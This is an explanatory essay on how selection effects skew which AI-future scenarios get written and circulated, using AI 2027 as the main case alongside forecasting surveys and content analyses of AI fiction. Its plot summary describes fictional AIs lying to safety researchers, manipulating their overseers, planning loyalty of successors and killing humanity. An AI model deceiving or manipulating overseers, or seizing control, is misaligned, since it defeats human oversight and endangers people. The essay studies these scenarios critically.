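# Selection effects in which AI futures get written and circulated

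## What an AI scenario is, with AI 2027 as the main example

An AI scenario describes one way the development of artificial intelligence could go, usually from the present to some years or decades ahead. Think tanks, bloggers, AI researchers and governments publish scenarios, and a handful have found large audiences. Readers see only the futures that someone chose to write and others passed on. A writer may pick a future because it is likely, but also because it is alarming or makes a good story, so published scenarios as a group can misrepresent what may happen even if every writer is careful.

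The most prominent example is *AI 2027*, which five writers published online on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the group. The text follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, over a few years as AI systems take over AI research and then surpass their makers in ability. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, people keep control and start to settle the solar system.

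### Scenarios, forecasts, plans and fiction

A scenario may or may not include a forecast. A forecast states what will happen, or how probable something is, and later events can count against it. It can also be made without a scenario. In a 2023 survey, for example, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites the survey and compares it with defence planning. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They consider whether it is plausible and would matter enough to need preparation.

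The scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), are far from forecasts. CFG chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster and whether twenty or more countries sign a binding safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. It left out one combination, in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse was the more useful case for policymakers. CFG stated that it did not omit this combination for being unlikely. The remaining scenarios therefore don't show which futures are most probable.

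A plan sets out what someone should do. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later work by Kokotajlo's group, is both a scenario and a plan (discussed in the podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Events in fiction need not be likely. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) writes that "Most stories are written backwards", from an ending the author already has in mind, while real events run forwards and are not arranged to entertain anyone.

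Published texts mix these kinds. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story, but they call it their best guess and aim for predictive accuracy. They also borrow from fiction. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the group's material to make it engaging, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts. The group says that the text is not a recommendation and that they hope it does not come true.

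The forecast in *AI 2027* is easy to misread. At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of human-level AI. Their medians, the years by which they gave it even odds, ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the scenario's notes. Each of them therefore thought it at least as likely as not that human-level AI would arrive later than in the story. This information was originally in a footnote, but the authors moved it to the foreword in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. By then, they had already pushed one of their median dates back by a year and a half.

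### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers define it differently, and the definition changes the forecast dates a great deal. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 when asked about the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also separate three moments that forecasters tend to treat as one: a capable system first exists inside a company, then people use it widely, then it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. Productivity gains from electricity in American factories came two to four decades after its first adoption. In *AI 2027* the gap is far shorter. OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms every human programmer in March 2027 and sells a cheaper version to the public in July.

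Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is called fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years.

The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI research is itself intellectual work. Once AI systems can do it, they help to build better AI systems, which do it faster still. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* has a unit for it, the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that in one week, with the help of its AI, a company makes as much progress on algorithms as it would have made in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier climbs like this:

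| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

AI 2027 includes two limits on what a high multiplier can achieve. First, it estimates that only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI researchers cannot produce, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. Second, research has diminishing returns. If ordinary research on a problem would have reached its limits after five to ten years, research with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days and then stop.

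### The plot of AI 2027

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often make mistakes. OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American firm is ahead, bets on AI that is good at AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, also fictional, is about six months behind and short of chips, since China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. In mid-2026 the Chinese leader starts to nationalise the country's AI research and to concentrate its chips beside a nuclear power plant. By the end of 2026 the American stock market is up 30%, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

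In February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The President responds with cyberattacks, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. A month later OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, and humans are no longer needed for coding. As training goes on, the safety team catches Agent-3 in fewer lies, but cannot tell whether it has become more honest or a better liar. Agent-4 follows in September. Each of its 300,000 copies is better at AI research than any human and thinks about fifty times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers tried to give it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find warning signs of the misalignment but cannot prove it.

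In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government and OpenBrain form an Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind. The text then branches according to what the committee decides.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is superb at office politics and wins the trust of the officials meant to watch it. Kokotajlo and colleagues mark December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. During 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their side to arm, and by the end of the year new factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs broker a peace built around a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries but serves neither. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological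 weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, and the company shuts it down. The enlarged team returns to a weaker design that reasons in readable English and develops a line of safer models from it. To stay ahead of China in the meantime, the President gives OpenBrain the computing power of five rival American firms. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. China's AI turns out to be misaligned and betrays its government in a secret deal with the American AI. By about 2030, poverty is disappearing, a bloodless coup has ended Communist Party rule in China, and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control. AI 2027 leaves open whether the few people who command the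 AI ever give up that power.

If two members of a ten-person committee change their votes, one of these futures becomes the other.

### How the authors say they wrote it

According to AI 2027, its writers worked forwards in time. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and carried on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, repeating this many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about how a crisis might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extrapolating existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, they say, the scenario involves much more guesswork. They thought the central development of 2027, in which AI goes from doing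 most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

They also say that they were not trying to reach any particular ending. That holds for the race ending, which they finished first. They added the other branch afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and they admit in the notes to *AI 2027* that it was harder to write because they were steering from a bad position towards a good result. The hopeful branch was therefore written backwards, in the sense Kokotajlo used in 2021. They add that it rests on optimistic technical assumptions and that they do not endorse many of the choices in it.

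Working forwards also depends on the author's judgment. At every step, somebody decides which next event is most plausible, and a different group would have decided differently. AI 2027 presents only two of the many branches its authors explored.

### The texts around it

*AI 2027* belongs to a short line of work that includes *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, for a workshop on writing such vignettes. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. He expected reality to diverge quickly from it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander joked that his co-author had got everything right, then listed exceptions, such as the essay dating United States restrictions on chip exports to China to mid-2024, when they came in late 2022. The essay is much less dramatic than *AI 2027*.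 Hype rises and fades, chatbots are fun but shallow, propaganda gets worse, and in 2026 world economic growth has still not sped up. Kokotajlo meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but the posted essay stops at 2026, before anything decisive happens.

Three years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI and then founded an investment firm, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). It is 165 pages long, according to Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The series has no invented company or characters, but it includes much of the plot that later appeared in AI 2027. Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He predicts that automated researchers will then make a decade of progress on algorithms in a year or less, and that by 2027 or 2028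 the American government will run its own AGI project in a race with the Chinese Communist Party. He also argues for the outcome he wants, as in the chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail".

Since then other writers have used *AI 2027* as a template. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) keeps most of the original setting, including OpenBrain and Agent-4, but assumes that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind.

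Four features of *AI 2027* matter most for judging whether scenarios like it are a fair sample of possible futures. Its endings are extreme, since humanity either dies out or expands into space. Its takeoff is fast, and in the race ending superintelligence arrives nine months after the first superhuman programmer. The United States and China drive events, while Europe and the rest of the world have little influence. It also has a decisive moment, a single event or choice that settles the long-run outcome, which in this case is a committee vote in October 2027. Aschenbrenner's essay shares the fast takeoff and the two-country race. *What 2026 looks like* includes a chip battle between America and China, but it has no extreme ending, takeoff or decisive moment in the years it covers.

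## What a selection effect is, and what "overrepresented" means

If small fish can slip through a net, catching a hundred fish that are all longer than six inches doesn't prove that the pond has no small fish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* opens with this example, which comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington.

A selection effect is a difference between a full set of cases and the ones people see, caused by how those cases reach them. *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine-tuning* (Bostrom and Carr, 2014) describes two ways it can arise. An instrument may reach only part of its target, as a net misses fish smaller than its holes, or it may reach everything but with "uneven sampling density". AI scenarios are a case of uneven density, since anyone can publish a dull future and some people do. The paper also distinguishes the effect from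 selection bias, which is the error people make when they ignore the effect.

Bostrom's *Primer* also describes the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, and many poor people, who strongly supported Roosevelt, had neither a phone nor a car. A second selection effect, in who replied, made the error worse. The poll's large size did not correct these biases. George Gallup called the election correctly with a sample one-thousandth as large and predicted the *Digest*'s wrong figure to within 1%.

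### Three filters between a future and its reader

A future has to pass three filters before it reaches readers. First, someone has to think it is worth writing about. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, wanted to give policymakers a broad view, so it deliberately left out most day-to-day disruptions and changes in particular industries.

Second, the future has to work as a story. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story in which an AI called Sable destroys humanity. The book's website says the authors picked this setup "because it's plausible and easy to write." They set the story close to the present because a near future needs fewer invented details, though they are unsure whether such a situation will arise soon. They also list slower openings they did not write. In one, AI progress stalls for years before somebody finds a breakthrough. In another, AI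 improves gradually and people patch its faults, until one day it can push them aside.

Third, readers have to pass the scenario on. Journalists, podcasters and officials share a few of the scenarios they come across, and most of the others stay where their authors posted them.

As the Alignment Forum's entry on *observation selection effect* explains, a sample becomes biased when a thing's chance of being sampled is correlated with one of its properties. If writers threw out 97 of every 100 futures at random, the remaining three would be a small but fair sample. The bias depends on the selection ratio, which is how many times more likely one kind of future is than another to be written and to reach a reader.

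Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 futures that people seriously expect, 200 are dramatic and 800 are not.

| Stage | Dramatic | Other | Dramatic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect it | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Someone thinks it worth writing (40% of dramatic futures, 20% of others) | 80 | 160 | 33% |
| It works as a story (50% and 25%) | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Readers pass it on (50% and 20%) | 20 | 8 | 71% |

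The filters favour dramatic futures by factors of 2, 2 and 2.5, so the selection ratio is 2 × 2 × 2.5 = 10. If *p* is the dramatic share of expected futures and *R* is the selection ratio, the dramatic share of what circulates is *pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.2, that is 2 / (2 + 0.8), or 71%. Anyone who can estimate *R* can also work backwards from the circulating share to the expected one.

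The same arithmetic explains why people always seem to be in the slow queue. *Observer selection effects*, from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gives the example of a slow queue that takes twice as long as a fast one. Someone who joins each equally often spends two-thirds of their waiting time in the slow one.

None of the three filters in the example is extreme. An editor who favored exciting drafts over dull ones two to one might not notice the preference. But together the filters turn a one-in-five minority into a large majority. Without the last filter, the dramatic share would be 50%. If the overall ratio were 20 instead of 10, the share would be 83%.

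Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one describes the futures still left at that stage. Suppose writers already know which futures make good stories and don't consider the others. The first filter then removes many of the futures that the second would have removed, so the second factor falls towards 1. Someone who estimated the two factors separately and multiplied them would count the same preference twice.

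### How many expected futures are dramatic?

The 20% in the example is a placeholder, and the real figure depends heavily on what counts as dramatic. The best data come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. In spring 2026 the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of historic technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts, on average, gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. The next survey asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 5% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 1% if it is slow (Forecasting Research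 Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

With a selection ratio of 10, these definitions give very different results:

| What counts as dramatic | Share experts expect | Share in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI ranks with agriculture or higher by 2040 | 35% | 84% |
| AI ranks with the rise of humans by 2040 | 11% | 55% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050, after rapid progress | 5% | 34% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050, after slow progress | 1% | 9% |

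So anyone who says that dramatic futures are overrepresented has to state which futures they mean and use the right kind of number. One LEAP result, for example, is a forecast of how a panel will vote, not a value for *p*. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes it, the average expert thinks that 23% of the panel will say the world of 2030 is closest to a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks, and that 28% will choose the slow scenario. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and still think it has almost no chance of winning a majority.

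### The limit of the model

The 1,000 futures in the example are ideas that people hold. They don't exist independently, as the fish in the pond do, because only one future will happen and authors draw on what they can imagine. The model therefore lets us compare the scenarios in circulation with people's expectations, but not with what will actually happen.

Expectations can be badly wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. So a set of scenarios with more fast progress than most forecasters expected could have been more accurate than their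 forecasts. That would not show that the filters select for accuracy, since they would favour exciting futures in a slow decade too.

Some futures are missing from the top row of the table because nobody has thought of them, and correcting the ratio can't add them. *Why did you pick this setup?* expects the real future to be full of messy details that would seem implausible in a story. It compares describing that future to describing today's world to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or listened to the radio.

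### Error, deliberate focus and disagreement

A lopsided set of scenarios can have causes other than selection, and it helps to separate them.

An author can simply be wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%. Anyone can measure this kind of error by waiting and comparing the text with what happened, but the comparison doesn't show which other futures went unwritten.

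Selection can also create a bias from errors that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose five forecasters predict a breakthrough in 2028, 2031, 2034, 2037 and 2040, and it actually happens in 2034. Their average is exactly right. But if newspapers report only the most startling date, 2028, their readers get a forecast that is six years too early, even though nobody lied and the forecaster who said 2028 was no less careful than the one who said 2040.

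Deliberate focus is a choice about what to cover. CFG left out scenarios in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them, and it published that fact and explained why. It also considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, to keep attention on the decisions that lead to each future. Deliberate focus is still a selection effect by Bostrom and Carr's definition, but readers who know how the scenarios were chosen can allow for it. They would be misled only if they took the scenarios for a random sample.

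Finally, people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk, according to Sarma and colleagues. If a group of writers sincerely gives dramatic futures a 70% chance and 70% of their scenarios are dramatic, they haven't filtered anything. Their set looks skewed to someone who would have said 20% because that person disagrees with them about the probability. One way to test for filtering is to ask writers for their probabilities and compare the answers with what they publish.

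That comparison is possible for *AI 2027*, which used its authors' most likely year for human-level AI, although their medians were later. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail, because a technology can arrive decades late but cannot arrive before today, and this puts the most likely year before the median. If every author wrote a scenario around their most likely year, the scenarios as a group would be set earlier than the authors expect, even if none of them preferred a dramatic story.

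### Three yardsticks

A kind of future is "overrepresented" only relative to some standard. The obvious standard is probability. By that standard, a kind of future is overrepresented if its share of the scenarios exceeds the chance that informed people give it. Another standard is stakes, where a future's share should depend on its probability multiplied by how much would be gained or lost, as in expected-value reasoning. A third is usefulness for decisions, where its share should depend on how much reading about it improves what people do.

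Judging overrepresentation by probability can give a very different answer from judging it by stakes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, even assuming rapid progress. If probability set the number of scenarios, there would be about twelve times as many about the smaller event. But a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, at least 16 million times the smaller event's minimum death toll, so almost every scenario would be about the catastrophe if stakes set the number instead.

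Usefulness is harder to calculate, but defence planners mostly rely on it when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to favour challenging scenarios, particularly those that nobody has prepared for, because preparing for hard cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones, and because planners tend to settle on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. They also point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that probability.

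A fire-safety manual describes only fires, although almost every building gets through almost every day without one. That suits its purpose, because readers use it to learn what to do in a fire, not to estimate how often buildings burn. But it would be a bad manual if every fire in it had already reached the roof, because readers would learn nothing about the burning pan they could have covered with a lid. They might also need a page on false alarms, since people who have heard too many stop leaving the building. A collection of AI scenarios that goes straight to extinction can fail in the same way, even for a reader who cares only about preventing extinction.

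Sets of scenarios that aim to cover a range raise a different problem, because they can give an unlikely outcome as much space as a likely one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes OECD scenarios in four broad classes that it calls plausible by 2030, with one scenario for each class. In one of them, progress stalls, and AI systems can quickly do tasks that take people hours but still make things up and need a lot of human help. Giving each class equal space suits a government checking whether its plans would survive each case, but a reader who treats the four as equally likely is assuming a forecast that the OECD did not make.

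Suppose that ten scenarios all come from one circle of friends. Each may be careful and plausible, and together they may match what the friends believe, but they aren't ten independent judgments. If the correlation between any two of the judgments is 0.5, the standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.5), gives the ten about as much weight as 1.8 independent ones. And if the friends became friends because they already agreed, adding an eleventh friend's scenario doesn't help. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *categorizing selection effects*, argues that more data from a biased process only makes a wrong conclusion look more certain. The set also does badly on usefulness, since someone who has prepared for the first scenario has largely prepared for the tenth, though it might still do well on stakes.

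Actual scenario writers know each other. CFG was influenced early on by *What 2026 looks like*, got feedback from Kokotajlo and Lifland, and used the computing estimates from *AI 2027* as an upper bound in its projections. Its staff also met regularly with other scenario writers in an informal AI Scenarios Network, where they criticised one another's drafts. That probably improved the individual texts but made them less independent of one another. The texts are still not all alike, since CFG's scenarios include a plateau in which AI progress slows.

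The fair standard for judging a text depends on its purpose. *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy, so probability is a fair standard for it. CFG set out to help policymakers, so usefulness is a fairer one. Readers make a mistake when they infer probabilities from a set of futures chosen for their stakes or usefulness.

### The dispute over selected arguments

Selection can act on arguments as well as on stories. The forecaster Nuño Sempere made this point in an essay on why he distrusts very high estimates of existential risk from AI, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. His own estimate was around 10%. He wrote that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into opposing arguments. People who find the case weak when they first hear it seldom devote a career to rebutting it, so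 the best sceptical arguments may never get written.

Sempere quoted a colleague's comparison with Christian apologetics. Christianity has far more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so a fair-minded reader who weighed the available books would find the defenders better prepared. The colleague added that being better prepared doesn't make a side wrong, since defenders of evolution, who were right, also compiled long lists of rebuttals to creationists.

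The main reply came from an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI. He argued that every widespread claim has been through some selection, and that usually this only means a reader has to search a little longer for the other side. In his view, the important arguments are available after decades of debate, and anyone can judge them on their merits. A tenfold difference in effort, he said, matters a great deal for finding the tenth argument but very little for finding the thousandth. He also objected to treating an organisation's large output of warnings as a sign of bias, because an organisation with good arguments would also produce many warnings.

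He also thought that some selection effects favored the view that AI is safe. Researchers who build AI far outnumber those who warn about it, and they have financial and social reasons to call it safe. MIRI itself was founded to build advanced AI quickly, and it lost an early major donor when it changed its mind. Another participant answered that this missed the point, since Sempere had not accused anyone of trickery and there was still no institute that paid people to argue against the warnings.

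The reply is fairly strong when applied to arguments. If the premises are true and the reasoning is sound, it doesn't matter who paid for the work or how many people were looking for a rebuttal. But a reader can only judge the arguments that exist, and Sempere worried about the ones that nobody developed. How much that matters depends on how thoroughly people have searched, which the two sides disagreed about.

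The reply is much weaker for scenarios. A careful reader can check whether each step of a story could happen, and can notice when a character's decision makes no sense. But they cannot learn from the story how many other courses of events would have passed the same check.

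## What counts of AI stories and scenarios show

The selection ratio of 10 in the worked example is invented. To measure a real one, someone would have to collect published futures, sort them into kinds by a fixed rule and compare each kind's share with what informed people expect. Researchers have sorted a good deal of fiction this way, though seldom by how the stories end. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of nonfiction scenarios such as *AI 2027*. The belief that dramatic futures dominate the genre is based on interviews, close readings and the impressions of people who read many scenarios.

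### How content analysis works

Content analysis means labeling texts by stated rules so that a researcher can count their features. The researcher decides which texts to include and how to find them, then picks a unit to label, such as a whole book, a scene or a sentence. A codebook defines each label. Two people then apply the codebook to the same texts independently and compare their answers.

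The percentage of items on which two coders agree can mislead when one label is very common. Suppose two coders sort 100 scenarios by takeoff speed, each labels 80 of them "fast", and they agree on 90. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

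Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure closely in *Scenarios in Computing Research*. They searched ten years of papers from the Association for Computing Machinery for terms such as "scenario building" and "speculative fiction", and found 555 records. Two of them screened abstracts in batches of 50 until their agreement (kappa) reached 0.94, and one then screened the other 355. They rejected 436 papers on the abstract and 60 more on the full text, which left 59. Of the papers rejected on the abstract, 183 used "scenario" in some other sense, such as a set of test conditions for a self-driving car. A keyword count of AI scenarios would have the same problem.

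The number of papers using scenarios grew from about two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024, and 21 of the 59 papers are mainly about AI. But Barnett and colleagues studied what computer scientists use scenarios for and how far they involve the public. Their corpus consists of research papers, many about workshops with possible users of a technology, and doesn't cover the think-tank reports and online essays that make up most of the AGI genre.

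### Hopes, fears and robots in fiction

The broadest survey of AI stories, and one of the older ones, is *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019). It covers 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorts the findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
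| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

In each pair, the hope tends to turn into the fear when people lose control of the machine. The two endings of *AI 2027*, an uprising and American dominance, fit the bottom row well.

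The scheme shows that writers have imagined much more than uprisings, but not how often they write about each hope or fear. Cave and Dihal paired each hope with one fear, and the table would look the same if 250 of the 300 works were about uprisings.

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, do give numbers. They worked with seven specialists from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, six critics and a writer, to choose 115 fictional AIs from works dating from 1912 to 2019. They scored each one for traits such as friendliness, consciousness, language and connection to a network, and two expert raters reached a kappa of 0.86. A clustering program then sorted the AIs into four groups:

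| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human: looks and acts like a person | 46 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy: a conscious vehicle or tool that works with people | 26 | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
| Infrastructure: a networked system that runs facilities | 25 | Skynet in *The Terminator* |
| Machine: an inflexible device with little intelligence | 18 | The Robot Mother in *The Mechanical Mice* |

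The finding that 40% of the AIs resemble people applies only to the sample, because of how the specialists chose the works. They looked for variety across periods and media, for social impact and for uniqueness, and where several AIs were alike they kept the original. If a hundred novels had copied one robot revolt, they would have included only the original. This is a sensible way to map a genre's range but a very poor way to measure how common something is, because it removes the repeated examples that would need to be counted.

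The infrastructure group averages 0.82 for friendliness on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it includes Skynet. Every AI in that group comes from a work written after 1970, so the networked system that runs everything is a fairly late invention. The set is heavily Japanese and American (55 and 52 works), and Osawa and colleagues warn that other countries may show different trends.

Film offers something nearer to a census. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, searched the Internet Movie Database for films about robots and AI and found 113. They fed the synopses, 565 pages in all, to a program called Alceste, which cuts text into short passages and groups the passages that share vocabulary. It produced six groups, which the researchers then named:

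| Group | Share of classified passages | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.07% | fire, shoot, gun, run |
| Support | 22.11% | ship, fight, escape, rebel |
| Relationship | 16.81% | human, created, future, scientist |
| Production | 13.95% | tell, know, must, need |
| Rule | 11.78% | says, ask, matrix, phone |
| Institution | 8.28% | computer, soviet, president, military |

The antagonist group is the largest, with 27% of the classified passages, but that is not the share of AI films about hostile machines. The program also left 27% of the text unclassified, so the antagonist passages make up about a fifth of the whole. A single long series can supply most of a group's passages, as the *Terminator* films do here and the *Star Wars* films do in the support group. The program also didn't analyze plots. It grouped passages with a lot of shooting in them, and Peiro and colleagues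 interpreted these as representing AI as an enemy. The figures support the more modest claim that the two largest groups, which together contain almost half the classified text, consist of chases and battles, whichever side the machines are on.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) report the largest counts in *SciFi-Benchmark*, which used science fiction as a source of ethical dilemmas for testing language models. They asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot behaves well or badly, and then to recall the moments when the machine makes a decision. The model also tagged 13,058 moments from 783 works by why the decision was a problem and how the machine behaved. The most common reasons were misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), a utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%), while self-preservation accounted for 5.1%. The most common behaviour tags were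 lack of empathy (18.4%) and deception (12.0%), and only 1.2% of the behaviour tags were "violent".

The data give only weak support to the apparent result that fictional machines go wrong mainly by misunderstanding people and seldom by attacking them. The model worked from memory, without access to the books or films. It said that Skynet attacks to preserve the planet, whereas in the film Skynet sees people as a threat to itself. Its list of works includes *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* three times under slightly different titles, as well as *The Electrical Life of Louis Wain*, which is about a painter, not AI. The low figure for violence also depends on how the model labelled events. For example, it labelled the robots' decision to capture humans in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* as a lack of empathy.

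In the same paper, Sermanet and colleagues report that the machines in science fiction act in line with human values only 21.2% of the time. This figure is more quotable but even weaker, because it is based on 51 questions from six works, among them *The Terminator*, *2001* and *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play in which robots wipe out humanity. One of the six, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, isn't fiction. The researchers also point out that stories have to interest paying customers, which may draw attention away from the more mundane problems that real robots will have.

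*Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* (University of Tsukuba, 2026) describes the newest study, which identifies the roles AI plays in films, animation, literature and games. AI appears as a tool, supporter, companion, equal partner and, in some works, an independent agent with its own goals. Like Cave and Dihal's pairs, these roles are good evidence that fiction portrays more than one kind of AI, but they don't show how common each kind is.

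### Opinions and close readings of nonfiction

None of these studies reports the share of AI stories that end in catastrophe, and fiction would be a poor guide to scenarios presented as plausible anyway. There is less research on nonfiction, and most of it relies on asking people which scenarios they think are circulating or on close readings of a few texts.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. The interviewees described a polarised set of stories, and all of them thought the polarisation was unhelpful. In the hopeful stories, AI solves all the world's problems or works like magic. In the fearful ones, it becomes superintelligent and takes over, or threatens people's jobs and safety. One interviewee called this a "story crisis", although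 Chubb and colleagues doubt that "crisis" is the right word.

When asked what was missing from AI stories, the scholars mentioned cooking, cleaning, gardening, care for the elderly, bird migration, music lessons and public services. Chubb and colleagues suggest that stories about these topics are less common because they are less sensational and so attract less attention and advertising.

This is consistent with a filter that favours drama, but it isn't independent proof of one. The paper states that it is not a study of the narratives that actually exist. Scholars form their impressions from the stories that reach them, which have already been filtered. If many dull scenarios sat unread on think-tank websites, the interviewees would probably still have called them missing. The interviews also predate ChatGPT by more than two years.

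*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text from MIRI, representing people who fear extinction, with one from the investor Marc Andreessen, representing those who want to speed AI up, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), representing critics of the harm AI does today. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text: what the future looks like, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change.

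Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps they study treat AI's course as fixed in advance, and that this narrows debate to extreme scenarios. The claim fits DAIR badly, because by their own description DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable and wants communities to be free to refuse it. They also deliberately picked manifestos by prominent voices, and people write manifestos to take a strong position. Three such texts can show how the camps differ, but not whether writing about AI's future is extreme in general.

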